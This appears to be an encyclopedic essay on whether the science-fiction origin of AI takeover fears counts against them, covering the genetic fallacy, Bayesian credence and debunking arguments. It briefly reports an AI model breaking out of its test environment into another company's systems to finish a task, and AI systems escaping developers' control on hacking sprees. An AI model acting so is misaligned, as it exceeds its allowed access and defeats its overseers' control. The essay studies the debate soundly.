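# Whether the fictional origin of an idea counts against its truth

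## The charge that AI danger is a science-fiction idea

Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) believe that advanced AI systems could escape human control and do catastrophic harm, including causing human extinction. One of the most common objections is that the idea comes from science fiction, since rebellious machines appeared in novels, plays and films long before anyone could build a machine that held a conversation. People who take the danger seriously tend to reply that the origin of an idea has nothing to do with its truth, and that critics who argue from it commit the genetic fallacy. Whether the objection or the reply succeeds depends on when, and by how much, learning where a belief came from should change a person's confidence in it.

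The debate intensified in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, posted on X that Anthropic and his earlier employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed it and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Sceptics responded within days, and many of them mentioned films.

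### What the critics do with the origin

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, had already written one of the fuller sceptical essays that July, Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He writes that everyone knows the takeover scenario because it is a "persistent trope of science fiction", but he infers nothing from this and rejects the scenario on other grounds. He argues that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and so there is no single scale on which machines could overtake people. He also argues that self-improvement runs into limits. A programmer may cut the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but no browser will fetch the page before the user asks for it. Finally, he argues that computers have only the goals people give them. His example is an incident from the same month,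 in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a library of AI models. He says the model was only finishing its assigned task, and that it dutifully reported the results.

Someone who fears AI can answer that a system that breaks into an outside company to finish an assigned task is close to what the warnings describe. Either way, the dispute is about how such systems behave. The case in Kaplan's essay would be just as strong without any mention of science fiction, which only explains why the scenario feels familiar. A contributor to Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* similarly dismisses a "Hollywood-style war" but bases the argument on AI's dependence on electricity, chips and technicians.

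The science writer Philip Ball goes further into the history in an essay for Prospect that autumn. He traces the threat from artificial beings from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which factory-made robots wipe out humanity, to *Blade Runner* and the *Terminator* films. Ball uses this history to explain how audiences react to warnings about AI, arguing that the AI industry has exploited it to set the terms of debate, so that a television presenter who hears a Nobel laureate endorse a 10 per cent chance of extinction can only say "wow".

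Ball also complains that commentators have done little to interrogate the "provenance" of Coxon's and Hubinger's claims, meaning the people who make them rather than any source in fiction. Journalists assume these people know best because they build the technology. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues more bluntly that work in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. This is an argument about testimony, and it has more force than any argument from Čapek, because a witness's position does affect how reliable their testimony is. But Coxon had left Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, the laureate in question, had left Google to speak more freely, so a commercial motive explains their warnings less easily than it explains a chief executive's.

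Paris Marx, a Canadian critic of the technology industry, treats the resemblance to fiction as a reason for doubt. Writing for the news site Zeteo in September 2026, Marx tells readers who think the threat sounds like the plot of a science-fiction blockbuster that they are "spot on", and that they should treat the industry's warnings with some caution. He claims only a resemblance there, not that the warning comes from a film, and resemblance alone is weak evidence, since plenty of true events would make good films. The stronger reason for suspicion is motive. Marx has elsewhere called the apocalypse scenario a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype the companies' products and play down more pedestrian harms, according to Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026). Andrew Ng also appeals to both fiction and motive in The Batch's *The Psychology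 of AI Doom* (2025), where he argues that takeover scenarios owe less to science than to science fiction, and that some of the people who spread them want investors, or want regulators to burden their competitors.

The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan makes the charge at full strength in *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), which the journal *Apocalyptica* published in September 2024 in an issue dated the year before. She writes that the "source of Turing's and Good's speculations is fiction not science". On her account, the mathematicians Alan Turing and Irving John Good were the first in the field to speculate about machines overtaking people. Turing listed the novel *Erewhon* in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, and the next year he wrote that we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Good remarked in the 1960s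 that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. Butler, however, had described the reasoning about machines in his novel as a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan treats the idea's origin as a reason for disbelief, concluding that the fear is irrational "given that fiction is not science". She also argues that believers cannot face their industry's responsibility for environmental and social damage, and unconsciously put rogue machines in its place.

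Her citations prove that Turing had read Butler, but not that he had no other grounds for his view. Just before he mentions *Erewhon*, he argues that thinking machines would not die, could converse with one another to sharpen their wits, and so would soon outstrip us. Whether or not those premises are right, they are about machines, and Turing brings in Butler afterwards as an illustration.

Other academic critics point to a later source. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, trace debates about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s, and according to Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro* they mean Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. They object partly that these visions are decades older than the large language models that now dominate the field. But the Vinge text that Farrell singles out in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, on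 his newsletter Programmable Mutter, is a nonfiction essay from 1993.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that science fiction can supply metaphors for thought experiments but no "valid foresights", because its makers tailor it as drama for popular consumption. This argument is more promising than merely citing the idea's fictional origin, as others do, because it addresses whether the way science fiction is made tends to produce accurate predictions.

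### The standard reply

Defenders of the warnings usually answer that this charge commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating where a claim came from as settling whether it is true. What future AI systems do will depend on how people build and use them, whether or not a novelist imagined it first. Pandemics are real even though films have been made about them. The defenders are right that "the danger is unreal" does not follow from "fiction is not science".

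The accusation that this charge is a fallacy applies to fewer critics than the people who make it suppose. Kaplan draws no conclusion from the idea's origin, so he commits no fallacy. Ball explains why the public is credulous, and people can be credulous about something true. Marx asks how far to trust a witness. Even Heffernan has a second version of her point, that among these thinkers "fiction often stands in place of any proof". This is a complaint about missing evidence, and the way to refute it is to produce the evidence.

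The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject that is now several years old, at least tries to answer the remark that superintelligence sounds a lot like science fiction. Without mentioning fallacies, it replies that Google had paid $400 million for the AI company DeepMind, that DeepMind had insisted on an AI ethics board as a condition, and that one of DeepMind's founders had talked about superintelligent AI in interviews. The reader is meant to believe the idea because serious people do. This reply is open to Ball's doubts about insiders, and it shifts the argument from where the idea began to whose opinion should count.

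### Four questions in one quarrel

The two sides talk past each other partly because they are answering different questions. One is whether AI will escape control or do catastrophic harm. The answer depends only on the world, so the claim could be true even if everyone who believed it did so for silly reasons.

Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether a given person is justified in believing so, which depends on that person's reasons. A film might convince a teenager that AI will cause a catastrophe, while a year of reading test reports might convince an engineer of the same thing. If the catastrophe happens, both will have been right, but the teenager will still have had no good reason to believe it.

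An onlooker with no special knowledge has heard both the warnings and the jibe about films, and wants to know how confident to be. The onlooker can't see the engineer's reasoning directly and has to guess how good it is, and the teenager and the engineer may sound equally sure.

How much attention the claim deserves from legislators, newspapers or research funders is a separate question. The answer depends on how confident we are that the claim is true, but also on the size of the harm, whether anyone can do anything about it, and what else the same effort could achieve. A one-in-a-hundred chance of extinction may deserve more attention than the certainty of a small nuisance.

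Critics who call AI extinction a distraction are mostly answering this last question. Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science and policy at University College London, who warns that regulators who build rules around a "future fantasy" lose sight of where the real power lies. His warning depends on whether the danger is real, since rules against a real danger are not rules about a fantasy. Wennerberg is more careful. He asks why so few people outside a small community take the warnings seriously, and he expressly declines to say whether they are true. Heffernan makes three different charges in one sentence of her abstract. She calls the fear irrational, which is a judgment of the believers, faults it for granting AI agency, which concerns the facts, and calls it a distraction, which concerns the public agenda. The only reason she gives in that sentence is that fiction is not science.

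### Three things called origin

"Origin" is just as ambiguous. It can mean the place where someone first stated an idea, such as the work of Butler or Čapek. It can mean how a particular person heard of the idea, which for most people alive today was probably through a film and for some was through Coxon's post. Or it can mean whatever now supports that person's belief.

The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says the scenario was "once chiefly identified with the Terminator movies", but that its current version derives from several episodes in which AI systems seemed to escape their developers' control and go on hacking sprees. The columnist does not believe the scenario, and blames the episodes on human handlers who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. But a sceptic who argues about the episodes has accepted that the belief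 now depends on them, even if it began in fiction.

Salon's *Are we in the AI end times?* (2026) uses the middle sense when it suggests that people's views on AI danger may depend on how deeply they "internalized" *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. But if films led some people to believe in the danger, they may also have led others to dismiss it, who found killer robots ridiculous as teenagers and have not considered the question since.

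The origin of an idea, the way a person meets it, and the evidence for it can all be different. A girl of twelve might see a film about a murderous computer. At thirty she works in computer security, reads the incident reports, and comes to think the danger is real. A novelist she has never read first stated the idea, she met it through the film, and the reports support it. The film matters to her justification only if the reports are poor evidence or if it led her to read them less critically than she reads other things. The second possibility is serious, and a careful version of the charge would have to show that it happened. The opposite also happens. Someone first hears the argument in a lecture, forgets the steps, and goes on believing the conclusion because scenes from films come easily to mind.

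### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

A person's credence in a claim is their confidence that it is true, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In the AI debate people call it "p(doom)" and state it rather freely. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that the blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Hubinger's figure of more than one in ten covers the next decade. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher whom Wennerberg quotes, gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year AI problems would stop people from going about their lives normally. Nobody can sensibly rank these credences, because they concern different claims over different periods. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND objects, in the Los Angeles Times column, that such predictions are "prophecies"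 rather than forecasts, because each depends on assumptions that no one can test. He is right that they are not measurements. But a credence is only a statement of how sure someone is, and a person who refuses to give one still has to decide how worried to be.

Bayes' rule describes how a credence should move when evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Alexander's range runs from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2. The credence that a person holds before taking a piece of evidence into account is the prior. The rule in its odds form is a single multiplication:

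odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a commuter's usual train fails to run one morning in ten. A colleague already at the station texts that there is no train today. She sends this text nine times in ten when the train is not running, and one time in ten when it is, because she misreads the board. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives 9 to 9, so the commuter should now think there is a 50% chance that there is no train. Most people expect a higher figure, but counting mornings makes the result easier to see. In 1,000 mornings, the train fails to run on 100, and she sends 90 correct texts. It runs on the other 900, and she sends 90 mistaken ones.

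Now the commuter learns that the colleague never looks at the board and decides what to text by tossing a coin. The text is then equally likely whether or not the train is running, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds return to 1 to 9, and the credence falls from 50% to 10%. Learning that a source is worthless removes what the source had added, but it isn't evidence that the train is running. The text would push the credence below 10% only if the colleague were a prankster who sent it more often on mornings when the train runs, which would make the ratio less than 1. If a second colleague merely forwards the first one's text, the odds don't change.

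The disagreement about AI danger can also be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Someone who starts with a credence of one in a thousand has odds of 1 to 999, and needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach Alexander's lower figure. A critic who says that the whole case came from stories, and that writers would have told those stories whether or not the danger was real, is claiming that the ratio is close to 1.

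## The genetic fallacy and its exceptions

Setting the likelihood ratio close to 1 because the idea came from stories is genetic reasoning, or judging a claim by how it came about. Defenders of the warnings call this a fallacy, but logicians have never agreed on what the fallacy consists of, and many now accept that some genetic reasoning is good.

### From Cohen and Nagel to Reichenbach

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term "genetic fallacy" to the 1920s or 1930s, and the philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel gave one of the early definitions in their 1934 logic textbook. According to Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, they were warning against a mistake of scientific method, that of describing how a science or an institution developed instead of examining its logic. The fact that geometry grew out of land surveying, for example,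 does not show why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.

Four years later, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach supplied the vocabulary that philosophers have used since. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps, even in scientists of genius, so no theory of knowledge could both describe it faithfully and be logically complete. He left the description to psychologists and gave philosophers the "rational reconstruction", which replaces the real steps between the starting point and the conclusion with justifiable ones. He compared real thinking to the way a mathematician finds a proof, and its rational reconstruction to the way the mathematician later publishes it. Finding the proof belongs to what he called the context of discovery, and the published version to the context of justification.

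Ward reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that this mattered so much to Reichenbach in the 1930s because it left no grounds for separating "Jewish" from "Aryan" science. A scientist's personal characteristics would have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is valid.

Karl Popper had drawn a similar distinction in 1934. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* reprints, he wrote that how a new idea occurs to someone, "whether it is a musical theme, a dramatic conflict, or a scientific theory", may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logical analysis of knowledge. His argument therefore treats a dramatist's idea and a physicist's idea equally at the start. But he also requires that every new idea be tested systematically before anyone entertains it seriously, and people who use the distinction to defend the warnings about AI take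 on that requirement too.

Later philosophers have used the two terms in so many ways that Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, doubts that they have any single meaning. She points out that even the original version differs from what most people take it to be, because the reconstruction has to keep the thinker's logical errors, and the philosopher judges them only at a later stage. She allows that a simpler version by Paul Hoyningen-Huene can be useful. It separates the question of how someone came to accept a claim from the question of whether the claim is justified. Hardly anyone denies that these are different questions, but people disagree over whether answering the first ever helps to answer the second.

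### Definitions that disagree

Klement compared logic textbooks and found that they define the fallacy in incompatible ways. Some count any judgment of a belief based on its history, whether favourable or unfavourable. Others count only rejections, and others classify it as a form of ad hominem, the fallacy of attacking the person instead of the argument. S. Morris Engel defines it as an attempt to prove a conclusion false by condemning its source, but his reason, that how an idea began is irrelevant to its viability, would also rule out supporting a conclusion by praising its source. On the broad definition, someone who believes AI is dangerous because Geoffrey Hinton does commits the same fallacy as someone who dismisses the danger because of a film.

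The label "genetic fallacy" also overlaps with others. In Dowden's example from *Genetic Fallacy*, a section of a current logic textbook, a senator asks a president who is responsible for a crisis, and the president replies that the senator has political motives. Dowden accepts ad hominem, avoiding the issue and the genetic fallacy as names for this mistake.

More careful definitions narrow the fallacy. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in the handbook *Bad Arguments*, confines it to conclusions that rest solely on origin. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy*, an entry in an online catalogue, confines it to cases where an idea's history is irrelevant to its present merits. These limits make the definition more accurate, but they also make the accusation harder to use, because nobody can tell whether a critic has committed the fallacy without first working out whether the history was relevant,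 which is what the two sides disagree about.

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science at Ghent University, thinks the concept of a genetic fallacy is itself mistaken. In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), he recalls that Nazi Germany was the first country to ban public smoking, and that the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans elsewhere. That argument was bad because we have overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful. Where nobody has such evidence, he thinks the history of a belief is often a good guide to its credibility, and he sees no principled line between the causes of a belief and the reasons for it. A reader objected in the comments that evidence never changes whether a claim is true, only whether it is reasonable to believe it. The reader is right, and the essay does not always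 distinguish the two. But Boudry's point still holds for reasonable belief, which is usually what people are arguing about.

He also concedes that an argument from origin is never deductively valid, meaning its premises never guarantee its conclusion, and that anyone who claimed otherwise would be committing a fallacy. A workable definition, then, is that someone commits the genetic fallacy by treating a claim's origin as settling whether the claim is true when the origin has no bearing on its truth.

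### When the origin of a belief counts in its favour

The traditional rule has a solid basis, because the truth of a claim depends on its content. Klement writes that whether the cat is on the mat depends only on the cat's position, not on whether a priest or a convict believes it, or whether the belief came from eyesight or a blow to the head. Similarly, an argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true, whoever puts it forward. Klement imagines a politician who supports gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would otherwise vote her out. Her motive doesn't make the policy wrong, and her courage wouldn't make it right if she had lost campaign money by taking the same position. Ward describes a man who correctly believes that the cube root of 27 is 3, but mainly because of a childhood head injury.

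But people often judge beliefs by their causes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning that AI could kill everyone, discussed this long before the present argument about films. In *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), he asks what could make a belief trustworthy if not the process that produced it. We can't examine every continuation of a chess game ourselves, so when the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a move, we trust it because we know how the program searches.

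Klement sets out the patterns in which such reasoning is legitimate. The simplest runs from the cause of a belief to its truth. If a woman believes that the cat is on the mat, and the cat's being there is among the causes of her belief, then the cat is on the mat. The argument is valid but nearly circular, as he admits, because nobody could establish that cause without already knowing where the cat is. A more useful pattern relies on the process behind the belief:

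1. A person believes a claim.
2. The belief came from a certain process.
3. That process produces true beliefs much more often than false ones.
4. So the claim is true.

Here the premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. His model of a reliable process is a person with perfect eyesight looking at a medium-sized object in broad daylight from three to ten feet away. A belief can also be caused by some other fact that makes it likely to be true. A man in a windowless office, for example, believes it is raining because his colleagues keep coming in with wet umbrellas, which usually mean rain.

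The origin of a warning about AI can support it in the same way. If an engineer came to fear AI by watching systems break out of their test environments, that counts in favour of the fear. A defender of the warnings who objects to all genetic reasoning could not appeal to that history.

### Why the origin seldom shows that a belief is false

Each of these patterns has a negative counterpart. In the first, the fact that makes a belief false helps cause it, as when someone arranges mirrors so that a cat under the mat appears to be on it. In the second, a belief comes from an anti-reliable process, one that yields mostly falsehoods, so we can infer that it is probably false. Klement accepts both as good reasoning but thinks real cases are, luckily, rare. He mentions teenagers determined to believe the opposite of everything their parents believe.

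Most bad ways of forming beliefs are only unreliable, meaning they do no better than chance. One example is the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions. Someone who believes a claim because the toy said yes has no good reason to believe it, but the toy is still right half the time. Wishful thinking is much the same, since things sometimes turn out as people hope. Discovering that a belief came from such a process removes a reason for holding it but leaves open whether it is true.

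A question can be open even when one answer is far more probable than the other. Boudry imagines a friend who claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and who turns out to have persecutory delusions. Nobody would still take the suspicion seriously. Ward discusses a similar patient, who claims that someone is monitoring all his daily activities, and insists that the diagnosis does not show the claim to be false. Boudry and Ward are both right. Like learning that the colleague at the station tosses a coin, learning of the diagnosis only removes the support that the friend's word gave the claim. A wiretap is again very improbable, but no less likely for him than for his neighbours. In Ward's case the illness may even make the claim more likely, because people who care about a sick man often watch over him.

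This helps to explain why some people take the remark that AI danger comes from science fiction as a refutation, while others find it irrelevant. Once we discount whatever the films contributed, a person's confidence that AI is dangerous depends on their other reasons. If someone has no other reasons and finds the idea outlandish, their confidence will be close to zero.

To conclude that an idea is false because it comes from fiction, a critic needs to show that fiction is anti-reliable, meaning that ideas from it tend to be false. Heffernan's inference, that the fear is irrational because fiction is not science, would at most show that fiction is no evidence. The stronger conclusion does hold for very detailed predictions, as in Klement's example of trusting an astrologer's prediction about a person's life. Taking a film or a play as a forecast is similar. In *R.U.R.*, a factory on an island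 makes robots out of an artificial living substance, the robots revolt across the world and kill everyone except one builder, and two of them fall in love. If we split a plot like this into ten details and generously give each a 70 per cent chance of coming true, given the ones before it, the chance that all ten come true is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3 per cent.

This calculation doesn't depend on whether the forecast came from astrology or the theatre. The detail makes it improbable, and a ten-step scenario from a sober government analyst would be just as improbable. Psychologists' experiments suggest, however, that vivid detail can make a scenario feel more likely. Klement notes that most astrologers avoid the problem by being vague. "A new love will enter your life" can come true in many ways, so trusting such a prediction is merely unreliable.

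The claim that capable machines might escape human control is more like the vague horoscope than the detailed one. It could come true through a military system, a trading program or a research assistant, even if no film plot ever did. But because it could come true in so many ways, the storyteller would deserve no credit if it did. Some warnings are more specific. Hubinger's warning that AI may well cause human extinction within ten years needs more support than the claim that control might fail, because it also specifies a result and a date.

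Grba's point that writers shape their material for drama suggests that they would write about robot revolts whether or not any were coming. This makes fiction unreliable about broad claims, but to be anti-reliable about these too, stories would have to favour revolts that are not coming over those that are. A critic could try to show that fiction is anti-reliable by counting the broad predictions in science fiction and finding that most have failed. But Klement warns that it is hard to say how widely or narrowly to define a process. The count would differ between all science fiction, novels about machines and novels by engineers, and the critic would need a reason to prefer one of them.

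### Explaining why people believe

Usually we don't know how a belief arose and have to guess. Klement, writing in 2002, imagines being asked where the 2004 Olympics will be. He is sure the answer is Athens but can't remember how he learned it. He knows he doesn't form such beliefs by consulting toys, so he concludes that he probably read it somewhere reliable, and he trusts it. This argument infers that a belief is true merely from its existence. He hears similar arguments, often crude ones, for the existence of the external world, for moral truths and for Christianity, on the grounds that the truth of these beliefs best explains why so many people hold them.

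A common defence of the AI warnings also has this form. Well-informed people, some of whom build the systems, fear a catastrophe, and the best explanation seems to be that they have good reason to. The *Superintelligence FAQ* comes close to this argument when it answers the charge of science fiction by citing what serious people have said and how much they have spent. It is fair to reply with an account of where the fear came from. If a critic can show that these people's childhood reading, or the company they keep, explains their fear better than evidence does, the argument fails. Klement says the same of other replies that look like textbook cases of the genetic fallacy, such as tracing a moral intuition to the speaker's culture when the speaker has appealed to it. Such a reply defeats the inference from the belief to its truth, but the belief may still be true.

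The critic has to do more than point to a possible rival explanation, such as Turing's reading of Butler. But a single new fact can overturn a good explanation. Klement writes that a man in a business suit who walks into a convenience store will probably buy something, unless he is also wearing a ski mask and waving a pistol. A mathematician who is nearly always right about her proofs has grounds to trust a new one, but weaker grounds if she rushed it under pressure to publish. A researcher's lifelong devotion to robot novels might be a fact of this kind, or it might be irrelevant. We can't tell which without evidence about whether such devotion distorts judgement.

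### Testimony and argument

Fallacy Files distinguishes testimony from argument, which clears up much of the confusion. A witness asks us to accept a claim on their word, so their honesty, knowledge and interests all bear on whether we should. Someone who offers an argument shows us the steps, and a valid argument is still valid when a liar makes it. Hinton's 10 per cent figure is testimony, so it is fair to ask what he knows and what he stands to gain. Turing's case for expecting machines to surpass us is an argument, so the books he read have no bearing on whether it holds.

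A film is usually neither testimony nor an argument, since the screenwriter does not vouch for the events and offers no premises. There is little point in discrediting it as testimony unless someone has been treating it that way, which viewers may do without noticing.

Most arguments rely partly on testimony, and Fallacy Files allows that the origin of a premise can matter even though the origin of the reasoning does not. An argument that AI systems will escape control because some have already broken out of test environments depends on reports of those episodes, and the companies that write many of the reports have an interest in the impression they give. Arguments can also be a biased sample. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay describes a drug company scientist who shows, carefully and honestly, that a new drug does not cause the side effect most likely to ruin its prospects, and who therefore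 never thinks much about any others. Every step is sound, but the work deserves less weight than independent testing. The reader who objected to Boudry argues that if an intelligent person could build an equally strong argument for either side, and everyone who builds them is biased towards the same side, then the existence of strong arguments is not evidence for that side. Someone who can't check the steps therefore has reason to ask who looked for the arguments and why.

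### Two defences of asking about origins

Ward defends genealogical critique, the practice of challenging a belief by exposing how people came to hold it. He first gives up its ambitious form, which tries to show that the belief is false. That conclusion needs an extra premise, such as "every claim with this kind of cause is false". The premise makes the argument valid, but the man with the head injury and the correct cube root is a counterexample to it. The weaker premise that most claims with this kind of cause are false needs evidence that critics seldom have.

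In Ward's modest form of the critique, the critic gives reason to doubt that someone has good grounds for accepting a premise in their argument. That person must then establish the premise, replace it or give up the argument. Ward's example is medical research funded by a drug company. The funding does not prove that the results are wrong, but it justifies a more critical look at the methods. Similarly, an AI researcher might take it as obvious that a capable system would resist being switched off. If it seems obvious only because the researcher has seen it in many films, a critic can fairly ask for independent support, and the researcher can answer the critique with experiments that support the premise.

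Ward insists that such critiques work case by case, against a particular person's or group's justification. They cannot discredit a whole tradition of inquiry, as Heffernan tries to do when she moves from what Turing and Good read to the fears of a field. He is less clear about why the modest version should persuade us. The drug example is persuasive because we already know that funding sometimes influences published results. Without comparable evidence about fiction, the critic is only asking the researcher to check a premise, which a careful researcher should do anyway.

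Yudkowsky is more interested in what people do after they discover that a source is bad. He grants that a belief's original cause is different from its present justification, which is everything now known for and against it. The chemist Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream, but this stopped mattering once experiments had established the structure. However, people change their minds less often than they think, and they tend to find support everywhere for an idea they already hold. So when a fundamental source turns out to be untrustworthy, he advises people to doubt everything that grew from it. A reader of the essay gives the example of a close friend who turned out to be a compulsive liar. The reader still remembered some of the friend's statements as facts after forgetting where they came from.

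He calls the legitimate use of origins "the genetic heuristic", a phrase from the commenter Hal Finney, and describes it as a rule of thumb for human minds. He cautions that people should be suspicious of accusations about a belief's origin when they already dislike the belief, and that technical arguments, where they exist, take priority over analysing the personalities involved. He adds that rejecting a source does not justify believing the opposite of what it taught, but that people should be extremely suspicious if they still believe the early suggestions of a source they have since rejected.

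These rules are awkward for both sides of the AI debate. People who first learned from films to fear robot uprisings, or to laugh at them, should re-examine their current reasons, even if those seem unrelated to the films. Neither group can claim the exception made for benzene, because no experiment has settled whether future systems will escape control. By Yudkowsky's standard, the origins of his well-known belief that AI is dangerous therefore still matter.

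One of his readers thought that even this gave too little weight to genetic reasoning, and proposed heavily discounting any argument from people who profit if it persuades, however good their evidence. Another said he trusts chemists about the structure of benzene without being able to say how they know it, so the advice to put technical arguments first is of limited use to anyone who can't judge them. The essay also gives no measure of how much doubt a bad source should cause. Someone might reconsider everything, return to the same belief, and still be unable to tell whether the evidence or the film was responsible.

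## Debunking arguments and what makes them work

Yudkowsky's advice to doubt whatever grew from a bad source doesn't specify what makes a source bad. Philosophers have worked on that question mainly by studying debunking arguments, which are arguments that a belief loses its justification because of the process that produced or sustains it. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, finds an early one in Plato's *Republic*, where Glaucon challenges Socrates' claim that justice is good in itself with a story about how justice began. Glaucon says weak people suffered more from injustice than they could gain by it, so they agreed on laws and called them just. Sigmund Freud later argued that belief in God comes from wishful thinking.

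Egeland sets out the form that such arguments generally take:

1. Someone formed a belief, or goes on holding it, by a certain method.
2. That method is epistemically defective, meaning roughly that it is a bad way to find out what is true.
3. So the belief is unjustified.

The words "or goes on holding it" matter because someone who first formed a belief after a frightening film may now hold it on a different basis. A debunker who discusses only the film would then be describing a method the person no longer uses.

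A successful debunking argument shows that a person's belief lacks support, but leaves open whether the belief is true. In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) describe Carlos, who hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and infers that Bob is a good student. Then Carlos learns that Alice gives everyone an A. This is an undercutting defeater, information that removes the support for a belief without being evidence that it is false. Bob may still be a good student. If Carlos had learned instead that Bob had failed all his other classes, he would have had a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the belief is false. A successful debunking argument against the warnings about AI would likewise remove our support for believing them without giving us evidence that they are false.

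A debunking argument has to show that a belief came from a defective method. The philosopher Alvin Goldman listed some methods that almost anyone would call defective, including wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and reliance on emotional attachment. Learning from stories is not on the list, so a critic of the warnings needs to explain what makes the listed methods defective. Egeland says that any such explanation must rule out only unjustified beliefs and show why they are unjustified. He thinks that the well-known proposals do explain something, but that each also rules out justified beliefs.

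### Explanations that leave out the truth

Richard Joyce, writing about moral beliefs in 2006, proposed that a belief loses its justification when we discover a complete and well-supported explanation of why we hold it that never presupposes its truth. If people condemn cruelty because their ancestors left more descendants by condemning it, nothing in the explanation requires cruelty to be wrong. A physicist's belief in electrons is different, because the best explanation of it mentions electrons. According to Korman's *Debunking Arguments in Metaethics and Metaphysics*, the thought behind such arguments is that if the facts do not explain our beliefs and our beliefs do not determine the facts, it would take a massive coincidence for the two to match, and we have no grounds for thinking that one has happened.

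Joyce's test seems to fit the charge about science fiction very well. We could explain a filmgoer's fear of AI by citing the film, the studio that wanted an audience, and the way frightening scenes stay in the memory, without supposing that AI will escape control.

But far too many beliefs fail the test, as the philosopher Shaun Nichols showed with two counterexamples that Egeland reports. In one, a woman believes that she will go to work at eight tomorrow. Her intentions and expectations fully explain the belief. That explanation does not presuppose that she will get there, since a train strike might stop her, but her belief is still justified.

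Claims that AI will cause a catastrophe are also beliefs about the future. A future event cannot have caused anyone to expect it, so we can explain the expectation without assuming the event will happen, however good the grounds are. The warnings would therefore fail Joyce's test even if they rested on decades of careful experiment. So would the belief that AI will stay under control, a weather forecast, and an insurer's estimate of next year's house fires. A critic may point out that we can explain the fear of AI without assuming that AI is dangerous, but we can explain every forecast, good or bad, without assuming that it is true.

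Nichols's other counterexample is the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who believed the caloric theory, on which heat is a kind of fluid. No such fluid exists, so the best explanation of his belief cannot presuppose that it does. Yet if Lavoisier had good evidence, his belief was justified. Joyce's test would make every false belief unjustified, even one based on good evidence. Similarly, if a researcher fears AI on good evidence and those fears never come true, the researcher will have been wrong but not irrational.

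Some philosophers repair the test by letting a belief pass if something that explains why the person holds it also helps to explain the fact itself. The woman's intention explains both why she expects to be at work and why she arrives. A weather front explains both the forecast and the rain. Suppose that training AI systems to finish tasks whatever the consequences makes them break out of test environments now and would make them escape control later. The alarm of engineers who reacted to the break-outs would then share a cause with the escape they fear. A filmgoer's alarm would lack that connection, unless the scriptwriter had also been responding to something that makes machines dangerous.

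This version is more useful than Joyce's because it specifies what a critic should look for, but it is hard to state precisely. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that on a loose enough reading no belief would ever fail, because the fact that there is something rather than nothing helps to explain every belief and every event.

Bourget and Mendelovici also offer a counterexample to every test that looks only at what explains a belief. Before Gabby has ever seen or heard of a Gala apple, a random cosmic event causes her to believe that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixes the belief so firmly that no later experience can strengthen or weaken it. She later sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, all of them red, and then learns about the cosmic event. Nothing that explains her belief has anything to do with apples, but they think she is still justified in holding it because she has seen the apples.

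### Beliefs that could have been wrong

We can ask whether a person would still have held a belief if it had been false, rather than what explains the belief. If they would have, the belief is insensitive. A filmgoer's fear of AI looks insensitive, since *The Terminator* would have been just as frightening if machines were always going to stay harmless.

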